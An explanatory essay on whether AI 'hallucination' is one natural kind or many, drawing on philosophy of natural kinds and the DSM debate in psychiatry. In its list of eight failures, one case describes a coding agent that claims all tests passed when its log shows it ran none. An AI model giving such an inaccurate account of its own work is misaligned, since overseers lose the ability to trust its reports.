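# Is AI hallucination one kind of failure or many?

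## What "hallucination" covers when said of a language model

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that is fluent and plausible but false, or unsupported by the system's source material. The word is now the usual name for the errors of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People apply it to a made-up reference, a wrong date, a summary that misreports an article, and a program's account of work it never did. Researchers dispute whether these errors are one kind of failure with one mechanism or several unrelated kinds. The answer affects how engineers detect them and count them in benchmarks, and how far to trust a developer's claim to have reduced them.

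### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* as a product:

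$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor in the formula is the probability of one token, given the input and the tokens already produced. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence that resembles many true ones can have a high probability. A true sentence can also have a low probability, because there are many other ways to say the same thing.

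The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers use examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers to adjust the weights further, so that the model follows instructions and behaves as an assistant.

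A trained model can draw on two sources of information. Parametric knowledge is what pretraining and post-training have stored in the weights, and it stops at the date when the training data end. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, which includes the user's question, any attached document and the conversation so far. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the context. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstention and retrieval are different remedies, since abstention prevents a fabricated answer but only retrieval supplies the missing fact.

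### From translation to agents

Engineers first used "hallucination" approvingly. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in computer vision it meant inventing useful detail, for instance to sharpen a blurred photograph or fill in a missing patch.

Machine translation research made "hallucination" the name of a fault in text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers usually cite this work as Lee et al.) Their test looks for instability by adding a stray word to the source sentence and translating it again. The new output counts as a hallucination if the original translation was tolerable and the two share almost no words. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case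 of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, print a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls, which their system translated as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". They placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults and listed the mistranslation of a name as a different fault, though a wrong name is now among the most familiar examples of hallucination.

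Even in this narrow sense, the failures had more than one cause. Raunak and colleagues estimated how strongly their system had memorized each training sentence by comparing models trained with and without it. They then added common words to the start of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others. This produced hallucinations for 51 of the memorized sentences and one of the random ones. In a second experiment, they left the input unaltered but mixed mismatched sentence pairs into the training data, making up about 12 per cent of the total. The type of failure depended on the pattern of the mismatch. In their sample outputs, a model trained on the same wrong English sentences paired with many German ones produced a fluent remark about a football player, while a model trained on the same German sentences paired with many wrong English ones repeated phrases in a loop.

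Researchers studying summaries could check them against the source article, so they applied a much finer standard. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it, even a single word, lacked support in the article. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misused material in the article and *extrinsic* if it added material from outside. One program produced an intrinsic hallucination when it wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", because the article named Khan only as a candidate's likely rival. Another placed the election in 2016, which was the right year but still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gave it.

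This standard treats faithfulness to a source as separate from truth. For 500 BBC articles, three annotators judged one-sentence summaries written by four programs and by the BBC's own journalists. Between 73 and 79 per cent of the programs' summaries contained something that all three marked as hallucinated, as did 76.9 per cent of the journalists', mostly because the journalists had added background from their own knowledge. More than 90 per cent of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions to be true and did not check them. They concluded that a summary may include information that is not in its document if that information is correct.

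Ji and colleagues then defined hallucination across translation, summaries, dialogue and question answering as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They also redefined the two subtypes, so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement the source neither supports nor contradicts. The remark about Khan would probably move from intrinsic to extrinsic, since the article does not support it or clearly contradict it.

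When a user asks a chatbot an open question, there is no source document to check the answer against, so researchers began to check it against real-world facts instead. The word "hallucination" then came to cover factual error in general. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, and *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the context. Some later schemes are broader. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eleven types, including leaving out a required detail and returning an answer of the wrong length or tone.

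Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error. They keep "intrinsic" for conflict with the context but give "extrinsic" a third meaning, inconsistency with the *training data*. A false answer is therefore not a hallucination if it agrees with what the model learned. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training data, because the address is not in the source. Under the newer definition of "extrinsic", it would not be one, because the address matches the training data. Under the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), even a correct answer is a hallucination if no training text supports it.

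Most recently, researchers have extended the term to agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as clicking, running programs or sending messages, and reads the results before acting again. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of earlier steps or to what the agent can currently observe. In one of its cases, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to the first, it tries to open the second colleague's chat, but the click fails. The screen still shows the first chat, but the agent proceeds as though the click had worked and sends the second colleague's password details to the first.

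This step added consequences, since an agent with a false belief about the screen can leak a password. It also brought in failures that involve no false statement, such as repeating a completed step. But it excluded errors caused by missing knowledge, which other authors treat as central. If an agent presses the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, Zhang and colleagues call the action wrong but not hallucinated. Bang and colleagues list missing knowledge first among the sources of hallucination.

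### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ even on a single, very simple task, so the variety of tasks cannot fully explain these differences. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) considers a program that must turn a database entry into a sentence. The entry lists three facts about a place: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian, and the price is low. The table compares the verdicts on four possible outputs under three published schemes, those of Dušek and Kasner, Ji and colleagues, and Thomson and Reiter.

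| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | not covered | not covered |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic hallucination | word error |
| "a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic hallucination | word error |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic hallucination | not covered |

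The first scheme groups the Norwegian restaurant with the vegetarian one, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the entry. Ji and colleagues separate those two but group the vegetarian one with the third output, which loses facts that the vegetarian one keeps. The Thomson and Reiter column is uncertain because, as van Deemter notes, their scheme could also be read as treating "Norwegian" as a wrong name and "veggie" as uncheckable.

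Van Deemter's fix is to ask whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If both hold, the two match. If only the first holds, the output is too weak; if only the second holds, it is too strong. If neither holds, the output either contradicts the input or is independent of it. This scheme fully applies only where the task is to express everything in the input. For an open question, it is hard to say what the input is. If it were all of the training data, no answer could count as hallucinated, because the data contain contradictions and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Bang and colleagues avoid that result by accepting support from any part of the training data, but their definition then doesn't count a falsehood as a hallucination if a web page in that data repeats it.

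Researchers also use the term inconsistently in practice. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35 per cent of recent papers on the subject define it as confident error. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization may well call that reply a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering may not.

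### Eight failures

The following cases cover most of what people have in mind when they use the word.

1. An invented citation. A model lists a paper with plausible authors and a plausible title that nobody ever wrote. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found such references in published conference papers, one of them with a serial number made up entirely of zeros.
2. A wrong answer that a rephrasing corrects. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model names Haruki Murakami. Asked which writer the Swedish Academy honoured that year, it correctly names Jon Fosse.
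3. A popular misconception learned from data. A model states that people use only a tenth of their brains, as many web pages do.
4. An outdated fact. A model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, after Paris has held the 2024 Games.
5. A summary that contradicts its source. The article dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary to 2021.
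6. Acceptance of a user's false premise. A user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong. There is no such shop, and the model describes its collection of novels.
7. An arithmetic slip. In the middle of an otherwise sound calculation, a model gives 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408.
8. An agent reporting a test it never ran. A coding agent changes a program and reports that all tests passed, while the log shows that it ran none.

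The Murakami answer comes from Liu and colleagues, the vaccine summary from Ji and colleagues, and the Olympics and bookstore examples from Bang and colleagues. Few of the definitions were written with all eight cases in mind, but their wording is enough to classify most of them. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* covers all eight if its definition is read broadly. Maynez and colleagues' definition covers only the vaccine summary, because the other cases involve no document, unless the agent's log counts as one. Bang and colleagues' definition excludes the misconception and the Olympics answer, since both agree with the training data. The arithmetic slip is hard to classify under that definition, because the training text may not contain the product in question. The unrun test is the clear case under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and it closely resembles the click that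 never worked.

### One definition, one cause, one use

People arguing about the word tend to conflate whether hallucination has one definition, whether it has one cause, and whether the category is useful, but answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A single definition is the easiest to supply, because a sufficiently general sentence will cover all eight failures. Liu and colleagues, for instance, define hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output. But a shared definition is weak evidence of a shared cause. "Fails to start" defines a fault in cars, and that fault can be caused by either a flat battery or an empty tank.

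Determining whether hallucination has one cause requires evidence about what happens in training and inside the model. In the translation experiments, hallucination arose in two ways within a single task. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or during generation, while allowing that they interact. Neither the experiments nor this classification rules out a deeper cause common to all of them.

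How useful the category is depends on who is using it and for what. A lawyer who must check every reference in a brief has little need to distinguish between kinds of bad reference and can call them all hallucinations. An engineer choosing between training a model to abstain and giving it a search tool needs to know which failure has occurred. Abstention would deal with the imaginary bookstore, but the vaccine summary was wrong even though the correct date was already in the context. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when someone claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". If the evaluation consisted mostly of invented citations, the figure can be applied to contradictory summaries and unrun tests only if those failures share something with invented citations that makes the same technique work on them.

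## What makes a category a natural kind

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects structure in the world, so that what people learn from some members holds for the others. If invented citations and contradictory summaries belonged to one natural kind, a result about the first would carry over to the second. The members of a grab-bag category, by contrast, share a label or a surface feature but no common cause that supports generalization. Khalidi (2023) points out in *Natural Kinds* that "natural" is an unfortunate word because it suggests a contrast with things that people make. Khalidi takes the intended contrast to be with arbitrary groupings, such as the chemical elements whose English names start with "b".

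### Gold and jade

A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can predict it for every other sample, because all gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. Jade, by contrast, is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemical composition. A measurement on a piece of jadeite is a good guide to other jadeite but a poor one to nephrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) therefore lists jade among the categories that people might mistake for natural kinds. But both minerals have a good claim to be natural kinds, so a category that isn't a natural kind can still contain them.

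A category that supports such predictions is *projectible*. A category P is projectible relative to a property Q if someone who knows that a thing is P can legitimately infer that it is Q. In Khalidi's example, anyone who knows that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin. Knowing that something has a mass of one kilogram supports almost no inferences except trivial ones, such as that its mass is less than two kilograms. Trivial inferences don't count, so if a researcher defines hallucinations as false statements and then finds that every hallucination is false, the finding is not evidence about whether hallucinations form a kind.

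### Why the properties of a kind go together

Philosophers largely agree that natural kinds support induction, but they disagree about why. The oldest of the main answers is that each kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else does. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived this view in the 1970s with thought experiments. Kripke argued that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that there is no gold. He also argued that a metal that looked like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid made of some molecule other than H₂O, and concluded that the liquid would not be water. In both cases, things that look alike can belong to different kinds, and the same may be true of AI outputs that are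 all fluent, confident and wrong.

The view that natural kinds have essences fits chemical elements and electrons but not much else. Biologists have found no genetic sequence that all fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* have and all other organisms lack. On that view, most categories in biology, geology and psychology are not natural kinds.

Richard Boyd proposed a more flexible account in the late 1980s. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. No single property is required for membership, and the boundaries may be fuzzy. Species were Boyd's main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates the mechanism with human height, which inheritance and selection keep mostly within a typical range. Children inherit their build from their parents, so few people in any generation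 are taller than 2.5 metres. A mutation or an overactive pituitary gland occasionally produces someone taller, but the same conditions cause serious illness and often early death, which makes such people less likely to have children.

Boyd's account has been widely followed in biology and psychology, but critics object to its reliance on mechanisms. Khalidi objects that an electron has no inner workings that produce its mass and charge. Even in biology, one kind may depend on several mechanisms. Chromosomes determine sex in humans, while temperature determines it in many reptiles, yet biologists generalize about females and males across both. Khalidi therefore still requires causation, but not a single mechanism. On this view, kinds are "nodes in causal networks", properties or sets of properties that recur and regularly bring about many others. Thermostats are what Khalidi calls a functional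 kind, one whose members do the same thing in different ways. They all switch a heater on and off in response to temperature, but some use a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and others use an electrical sensor.

*Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) goes further and removes causes from the definition. Slater argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for the inferences people draw from kinds. Those inferences require a cluster of properties stable enough to rely on, whatever makes it stable. Khalidi replies that a cluster without a known cause may be enough for prediction but not for explanation. An engineer might accept Slater's standard while a hallucination detector works, but want an explanation when a new model is released and the detector stops working.

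According to John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", the most permissive of these views, there are countless ways to divide the world into real kinds, and the right one depends on the question. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", while botanists place both outside the lily genus, and Dupré regards both classifications as legitimate. Real kinds can also cut across each other. In an example of Khalidi's, a lobster larva belongs to one kind with a honeybee larva and to another with an adult lobster, but neither kind includes all three animals. A coding agent's false report that it ran a test could likewise belong to one kind defined by how the error arises and to another defined by its effect on the user.

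### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Boyd hoped that mechanisms would fix the boundaries of kinds independently of human convention. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver objected that people still rely on convention when they decide which mechanisms define kinds, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

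de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, divides the objection into a boundary problem and a level problem, and works through both with multiple sclerosis. In this disease, immune cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and so disrupt the signals the fibres carry. The boundary problem is what to include. The mechanism might start when the immune cells bind to myelin, or earlier, with whatever triggers the binding. It might end with the disrupted signals or with the bladder trouble they cause. The level problem is how much detail to use. In the relapsing-remitting form of the disease, the body repairs some of the damaged myelin and symptoms partly recede. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never takes place. A doctor who describes the mechanism as immune damage to myelin will count one disease, and a doctor who includes the repair will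 count two.

A scientific dispute can stall over how specific a similarity must be to count towards a natural kind. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, describes an example from psychology, where researchers disagreed about whether concepts form a natural kind. Dan Weiskopf argued that they do, partly because people store all their concepts in long-term memory. Edouard Machery accepted the point about memory but replied that the rules for storing and retrieving different sorts of concept probably differ. The two agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about whether such a broad similarity counted.

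An argument about hallucination could stall in the same way. At the coarsest level of description, every hallucination has the same mechanism, because the model produces it one token at a time, but the model produces correct answers that way too. Every hallucination would be a kind of its own at the finest level, since no two outputs involve exactly the same computation.

De Canson replies to Craver by accepting that the level depends on people's purposes but denying that this makes kinds arbitrary. Doctors can treat multiple sclerosis as one disease or two, but they cannot group it with heart disease as a single disease, because no mechanism underlies exactly those two conditions. This is a good answer to the level problem. De Canson says less about the boundary problem, noting that philosophers have several rival theories of which parts belong to a mechanism and declining to choose between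 them.

Others reply by asking for less objectivity than Boyd wanted. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, identifies natural kinds with the categories that would best serve both people and a wide range of inquirers with other aims and abilities. Such kinds are fairly but not completely independent of anyone's point of view. Statisticians face a practical version of the problem when they use software to sort data into groups. Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which groups are the true ones depends on the aim of the analysis, although the analyst cannot choose what the data will show. Hennig advises researchers to say what sort of grouping they are looking for. Similarly, anyone who claims that hallucination has a single mechanism should state the level of description, which should be fine enough to separate failures from successes.

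### The cluster account applied to AI

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies Boyd's account to general intelligence in AI, but not to hallucination. Reynolds criticises a test framework by Hendrycks and colleagues that scores a system once in each of ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and speed, and gives each area 10 per cent of the total. Under this scheme, Reynolds objects, a system unable to retain anything new would lose no more points than one that was merely slow. A single test also cannot show whether an ability lasts.

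Reynolds proposes to treat general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, which has to meet three conditions. The abilities tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together when something disturbs them, and membership comes in degrees. An evaluator would therefore have to disturb the system and see what happens. One of the proposed measures starts from a system's scores in the ten areas. The evaluator changes the conditions, for instance by adding a delay or removing a search tool, and repeats the tests. For each change *j*, the evaluator calculates the correlation $r_j$ between the original scores and the new ones. The correlations from *n* changes are then averaged on a transformed scale, because correlations do not average well directly, and the result is converted to a number between 0 and 1:

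$$\bar{r} = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \operatorname{arctanh}(r_j)\right), \qquad \text{stability} = \frac{1+\bar{r}}{2}$$

A system scores close to 1 if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same, and close to 0 if the pattern reverses. The measure captures only the pattern, so the correlation would still be perfect if every score fell by half. Reynolds adds separate measures of whether a system retains what it learns across sessions and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

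The proposal's account of which abilities matter most comes from studies of people, and Reynolds acknowledges that experiments on AI systems may change it. The proposal is also based on the view that intelligence is a cluster, and its aim is to find out how stable that cluster is in a given system. With hallucination, the dispute is over whether there is a cluster at all. Disturbing a system to see which properties stay together is useful for both questions.

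### Four tests

No account of natural kinds is generally accepted, so a judgment about whether hallucination is a natural kind should not depend on a single account. Together, the accounts suggest four tests.

| Test | Counts for a natural kind | Counts for a grab-bag |
|---|---|---|
| Do findings carry over between members? | A finding about some types of hallucination, not already implied by the definition, also holds for types that played no part in the original study | The finding holds only for the types in the original study |
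| Do members share a mechanism? | One process produces the different types, and it is specific enough to explain why the model fails in these cases and succeeds in others | Different processes produce different types, or the only process they share explains correct answers equally well |
| Does one intervention change them together? | Acting on the proposed common cause makes all the types rarer, or all of them more common | One intervention changes some types and leaves others as they were, while another does the reverse |
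| Are they separable from other failures? | What the types have in common distinguishes them from other failures, such as faulty reasoning, even if some cases are borderline | What they have in common is equally true of errors in general |

The first test follows from what natural kinds are used for, and every account includes some form of it. For Slater, it is almost the only one that matters. Engineers could apply it by training a detector on invented citations and then running it on summaries that contradict their sources.

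The test for a shared mechanism comes from Boyd, with an added requirement that the mechanism be specific, which is meant to meet Craver's objection. If hallucination fails this test, it could still be a functional kind, provided that findings carried over between types with different mechanisms. Thermostats, for example, work in different ways and still support generalizations.

*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines a precedent for the intervention test in memory research. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to stop life-threatening epileptic seizures. Afterward, H.M. could no longer retain new facts or events but could still learn new skills. From this case and from animal studies, researchers concluded that memory for facts and memory for skills have separate mechanisms and are separate kinds. Their reasoning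 relied on the rule that two things are different kinds if they can be disrupted independently.

Craver shows that the rule has exceptions. Either of a person's kidneys can fail without the other, but both filter blood in the same way, so we don't count two kinds of filtering. A mouse contains many independent mechanisms and is still one kind of animal. Craver concludes that the rule suits activities better than objects, and only activities that also differ in what triggers them and how they came about. Hallucinating is something a model does, so the rule can apply to it. But if a treatment reduces one type of hallucination and not another, the two types should also differ in the circumstances that produce them before we count them as separate kinds.

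The opposite mistake is to infer a common cause from a common response. Paracetamol lowers fevers with many different causes. De Canson gives "fever of unknown origin" as an example of a diagnosis whose cases share only a symptom. Similarly, a model that refused every request would invent no citations and write no false summaries, but this would not show that the two failures had the same cause. An intervention is informative only if it acts on the proposed cause and leaves the model able to answer.

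The last test rules out categories that pass the others by being too broad. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom Khalidi quotes, required the members of a real kind to share a further property that is "common and peculiar" to them. If everything true of hallucinations were also true of arithmetic slips and misread instructions, the natural kind would be a larger category, perhaps error in general. If findings, mechanisms and interventions each applied only within smaller groups, hallucination would be a single name for several kinds, as jade is.

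### Man-made kinds and matters of degree

The failures of language models can form natural kinds even though people build the models. Vitamin C from a factory is the same compound as vitamin C from a lemon. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes rutherfordium, a synthetic element, as a good candidate for a natural kind. It describes bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound used in particle detectors, as a less certain case. Khalidi accepts artefacts such as thermostats as kinds because their shared behaviour has real causes, regardless of who arranged them. A language model's developers choose the training data and procedure but do not set the individual weights, so they have to investigate how its failures are related, much as they would with something they had not made.

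The models' shared origin may still limit how far findings carry over. Khalidi discusses kinds whose members are alike because they have a common history or because people copied them from one another, as with screwdrivers. Today's language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods. If that is why their hallucinations are alike, findings from one model may hold for its contemporaries but stop holding when training methods change.

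A harder problem is that many definitions of hallucination refer to something outside the model. For example, the answer that named Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympic host was true until the Paris Games made it false, though nothing inside the model changed. If any false answer counts as a hallucination, we could not tell when this one became a hallucination by examining the model alone. Khalidi allows that a category defined by a relation to something else can be a natural kind if the relation regularly plays a part in causes and effects. Switching a heater on when the room cools meets this condition, but being within a kilometre of Khalidi's nose does not. It is doubtful that being out of date meets it, since the change in the world had no effect on how the model produced the answer.

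The tests may also give no definite answer. According to Taylor, Boyd's account leaves indefinite how many properties the members must share, how finely to describe those properties, and when two mechanisms count as the same. Taylor concludes that there is no definite answer to whether concepts and emotions are natural kinds, although other philosophers have been confident enough that they are not to propose dropping both terms from psychology. Slater also treats clusters of properties as natural kinds to a greater or lesser degree. The mass, charge and spin of an electron always occur together, while the traits of a species only usually do.

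Findings about one type of hallucination could easily apply to other types to different degrees. A detector trained on invented citations might catch most false claims about obscure people, some answers that accept a false premise, and hardly any summaries that contradict their source. An engineer could use these results without deciding whether to call hallucination a natural kind.

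## What psychiatry learned from disputing its own diagnoses

Psychiatrists have argued for more than fifty years about whether their diagnoses are natural kinds. Like researchers who study hallucination in language models, they began with problems they could observe and name but not explain. The argument centres on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes and clinicians and researchers use in many countries.

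### Why the manual uses checklists

The first two editions of the DSM gave psychiatrists little guidance on diagnosis, and they often disagreed. In the 1970s, schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Great Britain because psychiatrists in the two countries approached diagnosis differently (Hyman, 2010, *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*). The disagreement mattered more once doctors had lithium, which works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia.

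The third edition, DSM-III (1980), replaced loose descriptions with checklists. It took no position on causes, since psychiatrists held conflicting theories and had little evidence to decide between them. The current checklist for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, and at least one of them must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The others include fatigue, poor concentration and disturbed sleep.

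The aim was reliability, which means that different raters apply a category alike. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Checklists have raised reliability for some diagnoses much more than for others. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed the same patients separately, and kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) but only 0.28 for major depression (Regier et al., 2013).

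The exact rules that make agreement easier can be arbitrary. DSM-III required six months of illness for schizophrenia, while the World Health Organization's manual requires one month of symptoms, and Hyman notes that no evidence favoured six months. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, on why a diagnosis of depression required five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

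Even perfect reliability would not show that a category is valid, meaning that it tracks something real. Two jewellers who sorted stones by appearance could agree every time on which were jade and never notice that jade is two different minerals.

### How psychiatrists tested validity

Ten years before DSM-III, Robins and Guze (1970), two psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, had proposed a way to test whether a diagnosis was valid. Their paper, *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, set out five phases: describing the clinical picture, running laboratory studies, excluding other disorders, following patients over time, and studying their families. Researchers were to revise the category as results came in and repeat the process. Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia and concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients with a good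 prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

In 1980, Kenneth Kendler expanded the scheme into eight *validators*, types of evidence for or against a diagnosis. They cover what precedes the illness (such as family history), what accompanies it, and what follows it (such as response to treatment). The Association's current guidelines list eleven validators and give priority to six. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) notes that the guidelines do not explain why those six have priority.

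The choice matters because validators can conflict. Rodríguez Puente describes two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. Clinicians applied the first more reliably, and it did better in follow-up assessments. Under the second, patients kept the same diagnosis for longer, and the subtypes ran more strongly in families. More measurements of the same kind can't settle which advantages matter more, so someone has to judge. The four tests for a natural kind could conflict in the same way. For example, one detector might work on two types of model hallucination that need different remedies.

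Psychiatrists expected evidence of validity to accumulate after 1980. Phillips (2013), in *The conceptual status of DSM-5 diagnoses*, calls what followed a "validity failure". Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses*, found little evidence for most diagnoses of "zones of rarity", gaps in the range of symptoms where few patients fall. Such gaps would mark a natural boundary between two disorders. They stressed that a diagnosis without a natural boundary may still be useful, for instance in predicting how a patient will respond to a drug.

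### How much one diagnosis can cover

Since depression requires five symptoms out of nine, two patients can share the diagnosis and only one symptom. The number of different combinations that qualify is easy to calculate. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms, but 29 of them include neither low mood nor loss of interest, one of which is compulsory:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}-\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}=256-29=227$$

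For PTSD the figure is far higher. The checklist has four groups of symptoms. A patient needs at least one of five ways of re-experiencing the trauma, one of two forms of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six signs of heightened arousal. The numbers of qualifying combinations in the four groups multiply:

$$31 \times 3 \times 120 \times 57 = 636{,}120$$

Galatzer-Levy and Bryant published these counts. *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress* cites them as a possible reason why it is hard to show in trials which PTSD treatment is best.

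Most of these combinations may be rare or never occur, so Fried and Nesse counted those that real patients had. Among 3,703 outpatients with depression, they found 1,030 different symptom profiles, more than 227 because they divided symptoms more finely than the checklist does. The most common profile described fewer than 2 per cent of the patients, and about half of the profiles belonged to one patient each.

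These figures show that patients' symptoms vary, but they are weaker evidence that the causes vary, since a single infection can produce a cough in one person and a fever in another. Some symptoms are also nearly universal among people with depression. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* analysed US survey data in which 95 per cent of people with major depression reported sad mood and 88 per cent reported a loss of interest or pleasure.

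The symptoms also have different effects, which is a stronger objection to treating depression as a single category. An earlier study of the same outpatients, *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment of Psychosocial Functioning* (Fried and Nesse, 2014), compared how closely each of 14 symptoms was associated with difficulty at work, at home and in relationships. Sad mood accounted for about a fifth of the variation that the symptoms explained, and sleeping too much for less than 1 per cent. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (Fried, 2015) therefore objects to the usual practice of adding the symptoms into one score, which treats them as interchangeable. A single hallucination rate for a language model has the same weakness if it counts an outdated fact and an invented citation as one error each.

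Patients also often meet the criteria for several disorders at once, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. In a national US survey by Kessler and colleagues (2005), 45 per cent of people with a disorder in the past year had at least two. One disorder might cause another, or both might have the same cause. The manual may also have divided one condition in two, or listed the same symptoms under two disorders. Poor sleep, fatigue and difficulty concentrating appear on the checklists for both depression and generalized anxiety disorder, so a patient with those three already meets some of the criteria for both. Comorbidity is therefore a reason to doubt the boundaries between disorders, but it does not show where better ones would go.

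### What kind of thing a diagnosis might be

A few psychiatric conditions have turned out to have a single cause. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* gives the example of progressive paralysis, a form of late syphilis that causes dementia and delusions as well as paralysis. Most psychiatric conditions have not been traced to a single cause, and there are several influential accounts of what they might be instead.

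Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, adapted Boyd's cluster account. They describe disorders as *mechanistic property clusters*, in which symptoms occur together because causes at several levels, from genes to social life, reinforce one another. *The autism puzzle* explains that they replaced Boyd's word "homeostatic" with "mechanistic" because "homeostatic" has other meanings in medicine. They also warn, in a passage quoted in *Loneliness as Cause*, that mechanisms may overlap so much that there is "no simple and single mapping from mechanism to diagnosis".

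The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed that the symptoms may cause one another. On this *network theory*, someone who sleeps badly becomes tired, concentrates poorly, falls behind at work and starts to feel worthless, which makes it harder to sleep. No hidden disease has to produce all five problems. The theory would also explain comorbidity, because poor sleep can set off symptoms of anxiety as well as depression. It is hard to test with surveys, since symptoms that cause one another and symptoms with a common cause can produce the same correlations. Experiments are more informative. Freeman and colleagues (2017) gave students with insomnia an online sleep therapy and found that it also slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations, so poor sleep was probably among the causes of both.

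Failures in a language model could be connected in this way within a single answer, because each new token depends on those already produced. Once an answer treats the Storyhouse bookstore as real, a description of its novels is a likely continuation. The false premise and the invented details would then occur together even if nothing else caused both. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that network theory is compatible with explanation by mechanisms, and the links between symptoms could themselves hold a cluster together.

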